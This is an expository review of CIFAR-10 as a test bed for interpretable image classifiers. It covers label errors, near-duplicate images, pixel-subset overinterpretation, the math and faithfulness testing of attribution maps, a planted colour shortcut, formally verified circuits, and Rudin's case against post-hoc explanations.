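Researchers still use these votes to test whether a model is unsure about the same images as people, as *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) does. In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, Singh and Pakrashi (2026) compared the votes with the predictions of eight networks. The people were unanimous on 35.7% of images and the networks on 83.5%. Most of this gap may come from comparing 51 people with only eight networks. If every person misclicked at random on 2% of images, 51 people would be unanimous on 0.98⁵¹, or about 36%, of images, and eight people on 0.98⁸, or about 85%. Their other measure, the correlation between a network's uncertainty and human disagreement, does not have this problem. It ranged from 0.24 to 0.55 across CIFAR-10H and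 a set of facial expressions, where 1 would mean that both rank the images identically.

All of these studies recorded people's answers but not their reasons. CIFAR-10 therefore allows a good comparison of a model's answers with people's, but there is little to compare its reasons with. The closest record of people's reasons is Karpathy's account of his own labelling, which he found "strangely dichotomous". Sometimes he recognised a distinctive part, such as a cat's ears, and at other times he relied purely on context and overall cues such as colour. A model that calls something a ship because the picture is mostly blue may therefore be doing what a person does with the same image.

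### Wrong labels and repeated photographs

A model's correct answer can also be counted as wrong because the official label is wrong. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to find 275 CIFAR-10 test images with suspect labels and showed each to five people. For 54 of them, fewer than three people accepted the official label. Most people agreed on the algorithm's suggested replacement for only 18 of the 54, and for 32 no answer had a majority. The 54 images make up 0.54% of the test set, compared with 0.15% for MNIST and 5.83% for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The true number is probably higher, since nobody checked the images the algorithm passed over.

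Other methods give counts of the same order. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) found that the most common vote in CIFAR-10H differs from the official label on 0.8% of images. *When VLMs Meet Image Classification* (Pang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) combined four models that handle both images and text with two tools for finding label errors, and counted 38 wrong labels and another 1,325 images with a second plausible label. The larger count is less worrying than its size suggests, because agreement between any two of the four models could be enough to add a label. Pang and colleagues also think that extra labels on CIFAR-10 often reflect uncertainty about one object rather than the presence of two.

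Label errors at this rate hardly affect a transparent model at 85%, which gets 1,500 images wrong, but they matter a great deal for models close to 100%. A model that matched none of the 54 bad labels could score at most 99.46%, so the systems at 99.6% must match some labels that most human checkers did not accept. Bad labels also distort case studies of failures. When Guo kept only the images on which the strictest combinations of classifiers built on pretrained networks failed, between 13 and 36 remained, and about half of them had wrong labels. Anyone studying a model's explanations on those images would often be explaining a mistake the model had not made.

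Repeated photographs make a model look more accurate than it is. Barz and Denzler searched for pairs of similar images, inspected them by eye, and found 286 test images with a near-copy in the training set and 39 with one elsewhere in the test set, 3.25% of the test set in total. A 110-layer ResNet classified all 286 images correctly, but its error rate on the whole test set was 5.3%. Barz and Denzler replaced the repeated images to create a new test set, ciFAIR-10, on which the average error of six networks rose by 0.41 percentage points. Only two of the networks swapped places in the ranking.

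*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) counts about 800 near-duplicates, which it defines more loosely as images of the same object in the same pose. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports that accuracy on the remaining images is only about 0.6 points lower.

Accuracy drops more on newly collected photographs. The 2018 paper introduced CIFAR-10.1, a set of about 2,000 new images from the same source as the original. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) reports that a ResNet-20 fell from 92.52% on the standard test set to 83.98% on CIFAR-10.1, and a ResNet-18 from 95.17% to 88.89%. Near-duplicates can explain at most about one percentage point of each drop. A two-point gap between a transparent model and a standard one is therefore small compared with what either might lose on new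 photographs.

### How to find the pixels that are enough

The strongest objection to CIFAR-10 is that a network can apparently do well on it for reasons that mean nothing to people. The evidence comes from a method that Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) introduced in *What made you do this?* The method finds a sufficient input subset, which is a minimal set of pixels that keeps the classifier's confidence above a chosen threshold when all other pixels are hidden. It hides a pixel by replacing its colour with the dataset average.

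Let $S$ be the set of pixels still visible, $x_S$ the image with all other pixels hidden, and $f(x_S)$ the network's probability for the class it originally chose. The search works as follows:

1. Choose a threshold $\tau$, such as 0.99, and an image for which $f(x)\ge\tau$.
2. Hide each visible pixel in turn, run the network, and record the confidence. Then permanently hide the pixel whose loss leaves the confidence highest:

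$$i^*=\arg\max_{i\in S} f(x_{S\setminus\{i\}})$$

3. Repeat step 2 until every pixel is hidden, keeping a record of the order.
4. Starting from the fully hidden image, put pixels back in reverse order, so that the last one hidden returns first. Stop when the confidence reaches $\tau$.

Suppose an image had only four pixels, A to D, and the network was 99.5% confident that it showed a cat. Hiding D leaves the confidence highest, at 99.6%, so D goes first. Hiding A next leaves 99.3%. Hiding B would then leave 80% and hiding C would leave 40%, so B goes next and C goes last. The pixels are then restored in reverse order. C alone gives 80%, which is too low. Adding B brings the confidence back to 99.3%, so the sufficient subset is B and C.

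The search continues to the end even after the confidence falls below the threshold, because hiding more pixels can raise the confidence again. The method guarantees that removing any single pixel from the final subset would drop the confidence below the threshold. The final subset may not be the smallest possible, because a CIFAR-10 image has 2¹⁰²⁴ subsets of pixels, too many to check.

An image may also contain several separate sufficient subsets. The method finds them one at a time, hiding each subset and searching the remaining pixels until those can no longer reach the threshold. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, Carter and colleagues looked for only one subset per image. Even if 25 pixels are sufficient, the other 999 may still affect the network's output when it is given the whole image.

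### Confident answers from 25 pixels

Carter and colleagues used a threshold of 0.99 and three kinds of network: ResNet-20, ResNet-18 and VGG16, a plain convolutional network with 14.7 million parameters. The average sufficient subset contained about 22 to 26 of the 1,024 pixels, or between 2% and 3%. The examples look like scattered coloured dots.

They then kept only the 5% of pixels in each image that the search hid last, about 51 pixels, and set the rest to zero. The original networks classified these reduced images almost as accurately as whole images. New networks trained and tested only on the reduced images did about equally well.

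| Network | Average sufficient subset | Accuracy on whole images | Same network on the chosen 5% | New network trained on the chosen 5% | New network trained on a random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 2.36% | 92.52% | 92.48% | 92.49% | 50.25% |
| ResNet-18 | 2.53% | 95.17% | 94.76% | 94.96% | 51.27% |
| VGG16 | 2.18% | 93.69% | 93.27% | 92.60% | 53.66% |

Four people tried to classify 100 of the reduced images. They got 19.2% right with 5% of the pixels visible, 40.0% with 30%, and 68.2% with 50%. Carter and colleagues think people did better than random guessing (10%) because colours still provide clues to the class. For example, blue suggests an airplane, a ship or a bird.

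Overinterpretation occurs when a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that mean nothing to people. It differs from overfitting, in which a model learns quirks of its training images and does badly on the test set. An overinterpreting model can do very well on the test set because the test images contain the same patterns as the training images.

A 99% threshold means little if the networks are overconfident, so Carter and colleagues rescaled the confidences to match the networks' actual accuracy and repeated the search. The average subset grew to 2.94% for ResNet-20 and 3.54% for ResNet-18, still far too small for people to recognise. For VGG16 it grew to 8.26%, but only 23 test images reached the threshold.

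Another reply, as with the grey squares earlier, is that the network never trained on images with 95% of their pixels blanked out. Carter and colleagues trained new networks on the remaining pixels partly to answer this. Those networks generalise to unseen images reduced in the same way, so they conclude that the remaining pixels carry real statistical signals that belong to the dataset and not to one model.

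That conclusion seems too strong. The first network's confidence determined which pixels were kept, so the choice of pixels can itself reveal that network's answer. In the same paper, ResNet-20s trained on pixels selected by a ResNet-18 averaged 94.88% accuracy, more than two points above what a ResNet-20 achieves on whole images. Removing 95% of a photograph shouldn't make it easier to recognise. More likely, the selection passed on information from the ResNet-18's more accurate predictions. Networks that had not trained on these reduced images did poorly on them, with another ResNet-18 classifying 25.8% correctly and a ResNet-20 classifying 29.2% correctly.

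The random pixels provide cleaner evidence because no network chose them. Networks trained on a random 5% of each image reached 50% to 54% accuracy, far below 92%, but enough to show that even 51 arbitrary pixels carry considerable information about the class. Carter and colleagues have shown fairly conclusively that a few meaningless-looking pixels can make a standard network confident. It is less clear how much of the network's normal accuracy depends on such patterns.

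### Whether the model or the data is at fault

If a network classifies an image as a cat based on 25 scattered pixels, a faithful explanation has to show those pixels, not the cat's face. Carter and colleagues therefore distrust explanation methods that favor pictures matching human expectations. When an explanation looks meaningless, people can't tell whether the method failed or correctly described a strange model.

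Carter and colleagues mostly blame the data. The patterns are present in unmodified training images and also help classify the test images, so training only for accuracy does not discourage a network from using them. On this view, better training data would fix the problem, and changing the model can help only a little.

The model and its training still make a difference, though. Subsets that convinced one network usually failed to convince another, even one of the same design, so the data allow many different rules and chance in training helps to decide which one a network learns. Carter and colleagues also found two ways to reduce the problem:

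- **Ensembling** averages the logits of several separately trained networks. An ensemble of five ResNet-18s reached 96.07%, and ensembles needed larger sufficient subsets than their members did. The likely reason is that the average becomes confident only when the patterns that several members rely on are present together.
- **Input dropout** blanks out a random 20% of pixels during both training and testing, which makes it risky to rely on a few particular pixels. It increased the size of the subsets and cost between 1.0 and 2.6 points of accuracy on normal images. On images with added noise, blur and similar damage, accuracy rose by about 5 to 6 points.

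Both results treat larger subsets as more meaningful, because people recognised more images when more pixels were visible. Nobody tested whether people could recognise the larger subsets from ensembles or dropout, so it is uncertain how much more sense those subsets make. A network trained to resist adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes designed to fool it, still overinterpreted.

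The objection also applies to transparent models. A transparent classifier trained on the same photographs can learn the same patterns, so being able to read its computation does not ensure that the computation makes sense. But the patterns would be visible in the model itself, without a search of half a million network runs per image. The designer can also forbid some of them, for example by not letting the model use single pixels.

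### Missing parts and missing concept labels

A model that uses sensible evidence might still be unable to show it at this resolution. People explain why an animal is a deer by pointing to its antlers, hooves or long neck, but in an image 32 pixels wide these may cover only a few pixels or disappear. Ho-Phuoc suspects that the tiny images increased confusion between pairs such as deer and horse, and expects that people would do better with larger ones. Enlarging the images before giving them to a network does not restore the detail.

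Low resolution therefore makes a bad result hard to interpret. If a model that looks for named parts fails on CIFAR-10, the approach may be wrong or the parts may be invisible. Peterson and colleagues welcomed the low resolution because they wanted to study disagreement, but it is a disadvantage for anyone who wants explanations based on parts such as ears and wheels.

The other gap is in the labels. CIFAR-10 gives each image only a class, with no official record of whether a particular cat's ears are visible, whether a bird is flying, or where the object is. If a model outputs "pointed ears: 0.9", the dataset has no label to check that score against. Researchers have to write a list of concepts and then ask people or another model to label the images. Two teams may choose different lists, and any mistakes by the labelling model become part of the standard by which they judge the transparent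 model.

### Whether small tests say anything about large models

Supporters of small tests argue that a method which cannot explain a small network is unlikely to explain a large one. ARC's work on the AlgZoo networks, which are far smaller than any CIFAR-10 classifier, follows similar reasoning. Small tests also let researchers check shortcuts that they will need for larger images. The original search for sufficient subsets takes 524,800 network runs for a CIFAR-10 image, or 30 to 60 seconds. A 299-by-299-pixel ImageNet image would need about 4 billion runs. Carter and colleagues therefore developed a faster version that removes 100 pixels at a time. It estimates which pixels matter least from the gradient, the rate at which the network's confidence changes as each pixel fades out.

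They also found overinterpretation on ImageNet. Inception v3, a larger convolutional network, needed only 9.14% of the pixels on average to classify an image with 90% confidence. For a pizza, those pixels were mainly on the edge of the plate and the table, and for a traffic light they were in the sky. A vision transformer, a different type of network, behaved similarly in the example they give. This is fairly good evidence that a problem first seen on CIFAR-10 can appear in larger image models.

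Sceptics can point out that when Carter and colleagues ran the faster method on CIFAR-10, it selected pixels near the edges of the image, unlike the original method. Both sets of pixels were sufficient for classification, but they would give a reader different impressions of what the network relies on. Nobody can compare the two methods on ImageNet, because only the faster one is practical there. This weakens the finding that ImageNet models rely heavily on the borders, but not the finding that small subsets of pixels are enough for classification.

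Guo's work on label errors is another example. A curve fitted to ImageNet predicted how many wrong labels remain as researchers select harder and harder images. On ImageNet it was accurate to within a few points for new families of models, but on CIFAR-10 it was off by 10.1 points on average. Guo's explanation is that good classifiers rarely fail on correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images, whereas ImageNet contains many difficult ones, with several objects or very similar classes. If a simple statistical pattern changes this much between two sets of photographs, the success of an explanation method might too.

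Casper's further worry, described earlier, is that researchers may succeed on small problems because they pick ones that suit their methods. CIFAR-10 partly guards against this, because other people chose its images and classes long before the current methods existed. But it has only ten classes, most of them easy to tell apart. A list of rules or concepts that is short for ten classes might become unmanageable for a thousand.

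A failure on CIFAR-10 doesn't settle the question either. Methods that depend on visible parts may work better on larger photographs, and forecasts about what a type of model can achieve have often been wrong. In 2011 Karpathy guessed that accuracy would be hard to push above 80% and might eventually reach 85% to 90%. By 2015 it had reached 95%, and he added a note that his prediction was "way off".

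## Explaining a standard network after training

A transparent design restricts what a model can compute, so it has to offer something people cannot get by explaining a standard network after training. Post-hoc methods for image classifiers mostly produce either attribution maps or circuits. A circuit is a subset of the network's parts that can reproduce the network's behaviour without the rest. Attribution maps are quick to compute but hard to check. Circuits can now come with mathematical proofs, though the proofs cover only small neighbourhoods of particular images.

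### Three formulas for an attribution map

The simplest map uses the gradient. If $f_c(x)$ is the logit for class $c$, the credit for pixel value $i$ is

$$g_i(x)=\frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The gradient of a logit with respect to an input value is the rate at which the logit changes when that value changes slightly. One backward pass through the network computes this rate for all 3,072 values in the image. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) points out that the gradient of a linear function $f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ is $(w_1,w_2)$, which describes how the function behaves everywhere. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient describes only the piece that contains the image.

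The resulting map can be badly misleading. Suppose a cat score depends on two inputs between 0 and 1, where $x_1$ measures how clearly an ear shows and $x_2$ measures how green the grass is:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-2x_1)+0.1\,x_2$$

A clearer ear raises the score until $x_1$ reaches 0.5, after which the ReLU outputs 0 and a clearer ear makes no difference. For a clear ear on bright grass, $x=(1,1)$, the score is 1.1 and the gradient is (0, 0.1), so the map attributes the score entirely to the grass. Yet removing the ear would cut the score to 0.1, while removing the grass would only cut it to 1.0. The gradient correctly describes the effect of a tiny change, but it doesn't show what produced the score.

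Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan proposed integrated gradients in 2017 to deal with this problem. The method starts from a baseline image $x'$, often plain black, fades the real image in, and accumulates the gradient along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f_c\big(x'+t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

With a baseline of (0, 0), the partly faded image in the toy example is $(t,t)$. The gradient for the ear is 2 until $t=0.5$ and 0 afterwards, which integrates to a credit of 1. The gradient for the grass is 0.1 throughout, which gives a credit of 0.1. The two credits add up to the score. Integrated gradients always add up to the difference between the score for the image and the score for the baseline.

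The choice of baseline is also a problem, because a pixel that equals the baseline makes the first factor in the formula zero and so gets zero credit. With a black baseline, the pure black pixels of a black cat get no credit, however much the network relies on them.

Integrated gradients also give an odd result for the tabby's two ears in the earlier example, where max-pooling keeps the larger of two responses, 1.8 and 1.7. If both responses increase from zero in proportion, the first ear's response is larger throughout, so it gets a credit of 1.8 and the other ear gets nothing, even though the pooled value would still be 1.7 without the first ear.

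Grad-CAM, which Ramprasaath Selvaraju and colleagues published in 2017, works on the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the response of map $k$ at position $(i,j)$ and $Z$ the number of positions. The method averages the gradient over each map to get one weight per map, then adds up the weighted maps and drops negative totals:

$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L_{ij}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

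In a ResNet-20 the last maps are 8 by 8, so the program enlarges the result to the photograph's 32 by 32. This network averages each map and then sums the averages with weights $w_k$, so $\alpha_k$ equals $w_k/Z$. Before the final ReLU, the 64 cells therefore add up exactly to the logit minus its bias. This closely resembles the sum of block scores in a transparent model.

The resemblance is only partial, because by the last layer of a ResNet-20 every cell can depend on every pixel. A high value in the cell over the ear shows where the evidence ended up, but some of it may have come from the carpet. The final ReLU also hides evidence against the class.

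### Removing pixels in order of importance

Nobody knows the correct attribution map for an ordinary photograph, so researchers test maps indirectly. The deletion test blanks out pixels in order of their importance on the map, starting with the most important, and records the network's performance along the way. If the map is right, performance should drop early, so a small area under the performance curve is good. The insertion test starts from a blank image and adds the most important pixels first, so a large area is good.

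As with the grey squares earlier, performance may drop because of the blank pixels and not because the ear is missing. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), the results also depend on how many pixels the tester removes at a time, what replaces them, and whether the test tracks confidence in the predicted class or the true one.

*Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (Singh, Barsky and colleagues, 2026) describes two further weaknesses of the insertion and deletion tests. The tests barely penalise maps that mark too much. In an example based on handwritten digits, one map marked 24.7% of the image as relevant and another marked 88.7%, yet both scored 0.889 on insertion and 0.164 on deletion. The deletion test also assumes that an image contains only one good reason for its label. If the network can recognise a cat from either ear alone, a map that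 correctly marks the left ear gets a poor deletion score, because the right ear is still there.

Singh and colleagues also ran both tests on CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer. They compared Grad-CAM with several variants, including Finer-CAM and KPCA-CAM, and attention rollout, which estimates how information flows through a transformer by combining attention values across layers. They also introduced LAX, a small network that learns to produce maps for an existing classifier. LAX multiplies the photograph by its map, feeds the result to the frozen classifier, and trains until the classifier gets the label right from as little of the image as possible.

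The results below remove or add a set share of the pixels at each step. The last column subtracts deletion from insertion.

| Network | Method | Insertion | Deletion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Grad-CAM | 0.668 | 0.339 | 0.329 |
| ResNet-18 | Finer-CAM | 0.674 | 0.352 | 0.322 |
| ResNet-18 | KPCA-CAM | 0.596 | 0.447 | 0.149 |
| ResNet-18 | LAX | 0.735 | 0.423 | 0.312 |
| Vision transformer | Grad-CAM | 0.587 | 0.613 | −0.026 |
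| Vision transformer | Attention rollout | 0.611 | 0.498 | 0.113 |

The difference between the insertion and deletion areas is useful because a map that ranked pixels at random would score about zero. Deleting a random 30% of the pixels leaves the same kind of picture as inserting a random 70%, so the two areas would be about equal, as long as both tests blank out pixels in the same way. By this measure, Grad-CAM is informative about the ResNet-18 but apparently not about the vision transformer, where it does slightly worse than a random ranking. This is good reason not to assume that a method that works on one type of network will work on another.

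LAX does better than Grad-CAM on insertion but worse on deletion. Singh and colleagues attribute this to CIFAR-10 images having several informative regions, which fits the earlier finding that a few scattered pixels can be enough to make a network confident. They prefer their own metric, which rewards a map when the network can classify the image from the marked region alone but not from the rest, and subtracts the share of the image marked. On that metric, with the ResNet-18, LAX scores 0.007 and Grad-CAM −0.225, largely because Grad-CAM marks about 60% of the image as relevant and LAX about 34%.

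LAX has an advantage in this comparison because its designers built it to do well on the metric. It is also trained on the correct labels, so the shape of its map could encode LAX's own classification of the photograph. High accuracy on the masked image would then partly reflect LAX rather than the classifier it is supposed to explain.

### Retraining the network and scrambling its weights

Retraining addresses the problem that half-deleted images look unfamiliar to the network. In one version, ROAR (remove and retrain), Hooker and colleagues removed each image's most important pixels, according to the maps, and trained new networks on what was left. If the maps had identified the pixels that matter, these networks would do much worse than networks trained after random removal. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* reports that several popular methods were close to random.

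Singh and colleagues note that this test requires training from scratch, rates a method over a whole dataset but cannot assess the map for one image, and introduces biases of its own. The new network is also a different model from the one under study. It can learn to use evidence that the original ignored, and the earlier experiments with random pixels showed that CIFAR-10 contains plenty of such evidence. A correct map of the original network could therefore fail the test. The pattern of removed pixels can also give away the class, for example if the blank area has the outline of a ship, so a new network may do well even after the removal of exactly the right pixels.

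Adebayo and colleagues changed the network instead of the image. They replaced its trained weights with random ones, either in a single layer at a time or cumulatively across layers until no trained weights remained, and compared the maps from before and after. A network with random weights has learned nothing about cats, so if its map for a cat looks the same as the trained network's map, the method cannot be showing what the trained network learned. They also trained a network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and checked whether its maps differed from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

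*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the methods fully passed both checks. For a handwritten 0, most methods produced very similar maps whether the network had learned real labels or random ones. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM among the methods that failed. Guided backpropagation is a version of the gradient that blocks negative signals on their way back through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies guided backpropagation's map by Grad-CAM's. Both produce sharp, attractive maps that hardly depend on what the network has learned.

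However, the images can confound this test. If a photograph contains one object on a plain background, a sensible map will highlight that object for almost any network. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) therefore used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. The maps then highlighted whichever object determined the label and looked different from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this version, so the test gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

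Passing is weak evidence, because the test can show that a map depends on the weights but not that it depends on them in the right way. A program that scrambled the weights into a meaningless picture would also pass.

Numerical scores for the test are also unreliable. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* describes cases where the scores differed between two sets of maps that looked alike. In *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability*, Göller, Amjad and colleagues (2026) applied three versions of the test to Grad-CAM on parts of ImageNet and got values at or near zero, which would normally count as excellent. They attributed these values to noise in gradient-based maps and concluded that the scores do not suit Grad-CAM.

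The same experiments also tracked networks during training. As VGG16 and ResNet-50 became more accurate, their Grad-CAM maps changed more in response to small changes in the image. Deliberate changes are a worse problem because they can alter the maps even when they are too small for people to see, as in two studies cited by *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*.

### A shortcut planted among cats and dogs

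None of these tests has a known right answer. Researchers can create one by adding a cue to the training images, then check whether an explanation identifies it. *Cluster Paths* (Kroeger and Bindschaedler, 2025) did this with the cats and dogs of CIFAR-10, adding a coloured square to each photograph. With 90% probability the square was red for a cat and blue for a dog; otherwise its colour was random. Developers of B-cos networks, a transparent design, instead get a known answer by placing several photographs in a grid.

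A small convolutional network trained on these images reached 96.5% accuracy on test images with the same arrangement. When Kroeger and Bindschaedler randomised the colours, its accuracy fell to 54%, close to chance. They conclude that the network learned only the colours. This is nearly right, but a rule based only on the square's colour would get about 95%, so the network probably learned a little about cats and dogs too.

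Their own explanation method groups the network's internal responses. At each of four layers, it sorts the responses to 10,000 images into two or three clusters, and it describes an image by the sequence of clusters it falls into. With 2, 2, 2 and 3 clusters there are 24 possible sequences, or paths. Just three of them covered 9,997 images:

| Images on the path | Cats | Dogs | Colour of the square |
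|---|---|---|---|
| 4,578 | 52 | 4,526 | blue in all but 2 |
| 4,572 | 4,531 | 41 | red in all but 5 |
| 847 | 416 | 431 | mixed |

The 52 cats on the mostly blue path are the most informative part of the table. They had received blue squares by chance, and the network grouped them with the dogs.

Attribution maps did well here. Kroeger and Bindschaedler show examples from four gradient-based methods, including the plain gradient and integrated gradients, and all of them placed nearly all the credit inside the red or blue square. Green and cyan squares, which carried no information about the class, got little credit. This is evidence that the maps reflect what the network uses, rather than highlighting any bright square.

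This is still an easy case, because the cue was compact, had a fixed meaning, and was almost all the network used, and the researchers knew what they were looking for. If a network recognised ships partly by an overall blue tint, its map would be spread thinly over the whole picture, and a person could easily mistake it for noise. The experiment does show that people can find a crude shortcut with the simplest maps and almost no effort, so a transparent model adds little if it only helps them find crude shortcuts.

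### Circuits with mathematical guarantees

Unlike maps, which describe only the image, a circuit describes what the network does with it. To check a circuit, researchers keep its filters running and hold all the others at fixed values, which is called patching. If the output hardly changes, the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour.

Most methods find circuits by rules of thumb or by testing a sample of images. For example, *EXP-CAM* (Suhail, Anand and Sethi, 2025), which studies ImageNet and MNIST networks, first finds a small part of the image that preserves the network's decision and internal responses, then keeps the filters that respond most strongly to it. In one case, that part included a dog's leash as well as the dog. The procedure can reveal details like this, but it does not prove that the chosen filters are enough to produce the decision.

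Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the sampling with proof. One of their test cases is a small ResNet for CIFAR-10 with 72 filters. Let $f_G$ be the full network and $f_C$ the circuit with all other filters set to zero. For a batch of images $x_1,\dots,x_k$, they require

$$\|f_C(z)-f_G(z)\|\le\delta\quad\text{for every } z \text{ within distance } \epsilon \text{ of some } x_j$$

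The circuit's logits must be within a tolerance $\delta$ of the full network's, both for the images in the batch and for every image that differs slightly from one of them. There are infinitely many such images, so sampling cannot check them all.

A program called a verifier can prove that a circuit's logits stay close to the full network's for every input in a given range. It works with ranges instead of single values. For example, if a pixel lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and its weight is −2, its contribution lies between −1.2 and −0.8. The verifier carries such ranges through every layer to get limits on the output. Hadad and colleagues give the full network and the circuit the same input, treat the pair as one large network, and use the verifier to compute limits on the difference between their logits. If these limits are within the allowed difference, the proof succeeds. The computed limits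 are often wider than the true range, so failure to find a proof does not show that the circuit is wrong.

The search for a circuit is simple:

1. Start with all the filters.
2. Choose a filter and ask the verifier whether the guarantee would still hold without it.
3. If so, remove the filter for good. Otherwise keep it.
4. Go on until every filter has had its turn.

Hadad and colleagues ran this on 100 batches and compared it with the same search using ordinary sampled inputs.

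| Search method | Average circuit size | Time per circuit | Circuits that meet the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled inputs | 16.5 filters | 0.23 seconds | 46.5% |
| Verifier | 19.2 filters | 2,971 seconds | 100% |

Fewer than half of the sampled circuits stayed within the tolerance across the whole neighbourhood. The proved circuits contained roughly a quarter of the network, only about three more filters on average than the sampled ones. However, each took about 50 minutes to find, about 13,000 times as long as a sampled circuit.

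Setting the other filters to zero is somewhat arbitrary, since a filter that outputs zero everywhere may never occur in the running network. Hadad and colleagues therefore tested a second guarantee, which keeps the images fixed and lets the filters outside the circuit take any values they could take on inputs from a chosen region. Circuits with this guarantee averaged 65.6 filters and took 5,409 seconds (about 90 minutes) each to find. Searches that set the other filters to zero or to their average values gave circuits of about the same size, but these met the guarantee 46.4% of the time with zeros and 33.3% with averages.

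A circuit of 66 out of 72 filters is nearly the whole network, which makes the 19-filter circuits less impressive. The two sizes are not strictly comparable, because the guarantees concern different changes. Still, the 19-filter circuits reproduce the network's output only when the other 53 filters are silenced, and those filters may contribute when the network runs normally.

A search that removes one part of a circuit at a time can also stop before it reaches the smallest circuit. Suppose a circuit computes $x_2$ by combining three parts with XOR, which outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. One part outputs $x_2$ and the other two both output $x_1$. Removing any one part changes the result, so the search stops. Removing both copies of $x_1$ would leave the result unchanged, because they cancel.

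Hadad and colleagues prove that their search avoids this problem when a circuit must satisfy both guarantees and some conditions on the permitted values hold. Removing any group of filters from such a circuit then breaks it, though a smaller circuit made of different filters may exist. To look for the smallest circuit, they search for small groups of filters whose joint removal breaks the guarantee. Every valid circuit must contain at least one filter from each of these groups. For example, if removing filters 3 and 7 breaks the guarantee, and so does removing 7 and 12, a circuit needs either filter 7 or both 3 and 12. The size of the smallest selection that covers every group is a lower limit on circuit size. In some runs the simple search had already reached that limit, so its circuit was provably as small as possible.

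### What a proved circuit leaves unexplained

The proof identifies 19 filters and guarantees that they reproduce the network's logits within a tolerance, but it doesn't show what any of them respond to. In the cats-and-dogs experiment, the proof would look the same whether the circuit's filters all detected red or detected ears. Someone would still have to study the filters one by one, and weights beyond the first layer are hard to interpret.

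The guarantee is also local, covering only one batch of images and others very close to them. The limit on how far an image can differ comes from a competition for verifiers, where the usual concern is changes too small to alter what a picture shows. Another photograph of the same cat from a different angle would almost certainly fall outside that limit. Each batch has its own circuit, and circuit sizes vary widely, averaging 19 filters with a standard deviation of about 10. Even a hundred proved circuits would not provide a global explanation of the network. Verifiers also still struggle with large modern networks, as Hadad and colleagues acknowledge.

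Recent work makes interpreting individual filters look more feasible. A neuron is a single unit of a network, and its closest counterpart in a convolutional layer is a filter. For years many researchers believed that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron. Their most famous example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early network for ImageNet photographs, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread this evidence. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he now thinks the neuron detects a pointed, V-shaped outline, since it also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces. Cammarata says that almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but that 99% to 100% are in a network of the same size,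 trained on the same data, with later design improvements.

Most of the other figures concern language models. IBTimes UK reports Cammarata's preliminary estimates for one of them, Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative responses separately: nearly 90% of these responses have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from the same company, Goodfire, concludes that neurons can be described briefly and behave predictably.

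*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines both what makes each neuron in a language model respond and what the neuron adds to the output. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose. He also worries, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, that people may understand part of what a neuron does with no guarantee that they understand all of it. A proved circuit does guarantee that nothing important is missing from a narrow claim, but it doesn't give the parts any meaning. Combining proved circuits with neuron meanings on a CIFAR-10 network seems an obvious next step. The results for InceptionV1 are encouraging,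 but they come from larger photographs and a thousand classes, and a small network with 72 filters may have to use each filter for more purposes.

### Rudin's argument against separate explanations

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, holds that better methods will not remove the basic problem. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that an explanation separate from the model must sometimes be wrong. Her reasoning can be set out in four steps:

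1. A post-hoc explanation is a separate account that approximates what the model computes.
2. If it matched the model perfectly, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the original.
3. People keep the original, so the explanation does not match it perfectly.
4. The explanation is therefore wrong about some inputs, and a user with a new input cannot tell whether it is one of them.

Rudin concludes that for important decisions, such as in medicine or criminal justice, people should use a model that serves as its own explanation. Her example is an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time and is therefore wrong 10% of the time. In a test of cluster paths on celebrity photographs sorted into five hair types, a simple model given only the paths matched about 90% of the network's decisions, so it would give the wrong account of about one decision in ten.

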